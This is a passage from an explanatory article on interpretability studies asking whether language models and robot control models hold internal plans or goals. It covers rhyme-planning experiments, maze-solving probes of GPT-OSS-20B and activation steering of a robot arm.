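Ma and Rui's results agree with those of Maar and colleagues about where edits work. Steering at the line break clearly worked in only two of the model sizes that Maar and colleagues tested, one of which was the same Gemma 3 model. The two groups disagree about what an edit at the last word changes. Maar and colleagues think it changes a representation of the planned rhyme, whereas Ma and Rui think most models have no such plan and keep using the first line as they write.

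If Ma and Rui are right, the edit is like giving the warehouse robot a false belief about where the red box is. The model still has the goal of rhyming with the first line but has the wrong record of how that line ended. The layers where the edit works support this interpretation. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word typically worked in the lower layers, and several of Ma and Rui's example patches are in the first few layers. That early in the network, replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is almost the same as retyping the word.

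Anthropic's "green" experiment is harder to explain as a false belief. If the edit had made the model misrepresent the first line as ending in "green", the second line should have ended in a rhyme such as "seen". Instead, it ended in "green" itself, as expected if the edit had replaced the planned word.

Evidence from very small models is weaker still. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion. Injecting a feature changed the rhyme only when it was injected at the final token of the prompt, not at the line break. In the main example, the prompt already contained almost all of the last line, up to "And found a hidden passage". Injecting the feature there raised the probability of "around" to 46 per cent, which is a large effect, but the model had no words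 left to plan.

Jacopin also found that ordinary steering vectors failed to change the rhyme in the Gemma model, but Maar and colleagues found that they worked across model families. The experiments used different prompts, and Jacopin has since said that the negative conclusion applies only to the methods tested.

### A destination in a text maze

Reaching a destination can take many decisions, while a planned rhyme is only one word. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through small mazes. At each turn the model received the maze as a grid of characters, with A for its own position, G for the destination and # for walls. Moving the G would change the destination. The model wrote out some reasoning and then chose one of four directions.

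The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the maze from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. Each probe took the activations and a pair of coordinates and predicted what was on that square. A small neural network was right for up to 75.7 per cent of squares, depending on the size of the maze. A linear probe was right for only 39.1 per cent on mazes of the size where the network did best. The probes got information about the maze only from the activations, so it must have been there, but not in a form that a linear probe could read well.

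In the reconstructed maps, the probe usually marked the correct square as the destination, but often marked several of its neighbours too. In the largest mazes, 15 squares on each side, its best single prediction was on average less than two steps from the real destination.

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map recovered by the probes fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, and the destination became harder to locate. Another probe, trained to predict the model's next ten moves, got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better using activations from before reasoning, but it still predicted all of the first five moves in only 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

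Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the maze broadly to representing the immediate choice. The model can also attend to the reasoning it has just written, so it may have less use for a map at the tokens the researchers examined. In either case, someone trying to replace the destination might have to look for it in different places before and after the reasoning.

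The researchers also compared the model's moves with the best route on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map, with the goal still in place. But at every maze size, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly or considerably better than the reconstructed one. Many errors in the reconstructed maps may therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

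### A useless key

Some of the model's mistakes suggest that a written goal does not completely control its behaviour. In one set of mazes, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the destination, and it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75 per cent were towards the key.

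Another maze had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the destination 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent in an identical maze without the key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt could also be responsible, because it explained at length how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A version that never mentioned doors would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the attraction to keys persisted, it would resemble the mouse's lasting attraction to the top-right corner.

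### Editing the destination

For most of this study, the researchers read the model's activations without changing them. They also tried some preliminary activation patching, using pairs of mazes that differed in the position of either the agent or the destination and required different first moves. They checked whether a patch made the model switch from one first move to the other. They did not give the model a new destination by editing its goal separately.

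Patching one layer at a time failed in all 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once always changed the move when applied to the maze tokens or to the token just before the answer.

Neither successful patch isolates a goal. Replacing the activations at every layer for the maze's tokens gives the rest of the network what it would have received from the other maze, which is nearly the same as moving the G in the text. Replacing them at every layer just before the answer copies the result of the decision. The researchers tested only three individual layers and measured only the next move, so the model might still have a destination that a more precise edit could replace.

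### A robot arm and two mugs

Some robots use vision-language-action models, which extend a language model to take in camera images along with a written instruction and to output movements. As with other language models, a user can change the task by changing the instruction.

In September 2026, Jeong, Choi and colleagues tested whether editing the activations could also change what such a robot does (*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*). They ran a model called OpenVLA-OFT in a simulator and instructed it to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right plate. The model plans eight short movements at a time, carries them out, and then processes a new view of the scene.

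The researchers trained a probe to predict how a given series of movements would shift each mug. On new runs, it explained between 90 and 98 per cent of the variation in how the mugs moved. They then combined the probe with the part of the network that turns the last layer's activations into movements, and used the combination to compute steering vectors for that layer. Each vector points in the direction that should most quickly increase a chosen quantity, such as closeness to a mug. In 138 of the 140 combinations of scene and quantity they tested, the chosen quantity rose steadily with the strength of the edit.

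A direction taken from an ordinary probe of the current scene was much less reliable. When the aim was to bring the white mug closer to its plate, the full method typically reduced the distance by 11.9 millimetres, while the ordinary probe's direction increased it by 11.3 millimetres. As with the rhymes at the line break, a direction that could be used to read a quantity from the activations did not necessarily control it.

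Finally, Jeong and colleagues steered the arm continuously for 2.4 seconds, recomputing the edit each time the model planned new movements. The table gives the distance between the end of the arm and the chosen mug after those 2.4 seconds.

| Mug chosen for steering | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 cm | 11.8 cm | 9 cm |
| Yellow-and-white | 29.8 cm | 26.9 cm | 24.1 cm |

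The arm kept its original task throughout. When the researchers steered it towards the yellow-and-white mug, it still headed for the white one, which came first in the instruction. The edit bent its path by only a few centimetres.

One would expect this from an edit so late in the network. By the last layer, the model has already combined the instruction with the camera images and mostly only has to turn the result into movements. It also rereads the original instruction each time it plans. In the warehouse example, the edit would be like nudging the robot's path while leaving the request for a red box in place.

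The experiment covered one task and a few seconds of movement, and the researchers designed the edit to change distances, not to switch tasks. An edit in an earlier layer might have a larger effect. It would count as changing the task only if it made the arm pick up the yellow-and-white mug first and continue with that task after the next camera image, with the written instruction unchanged.
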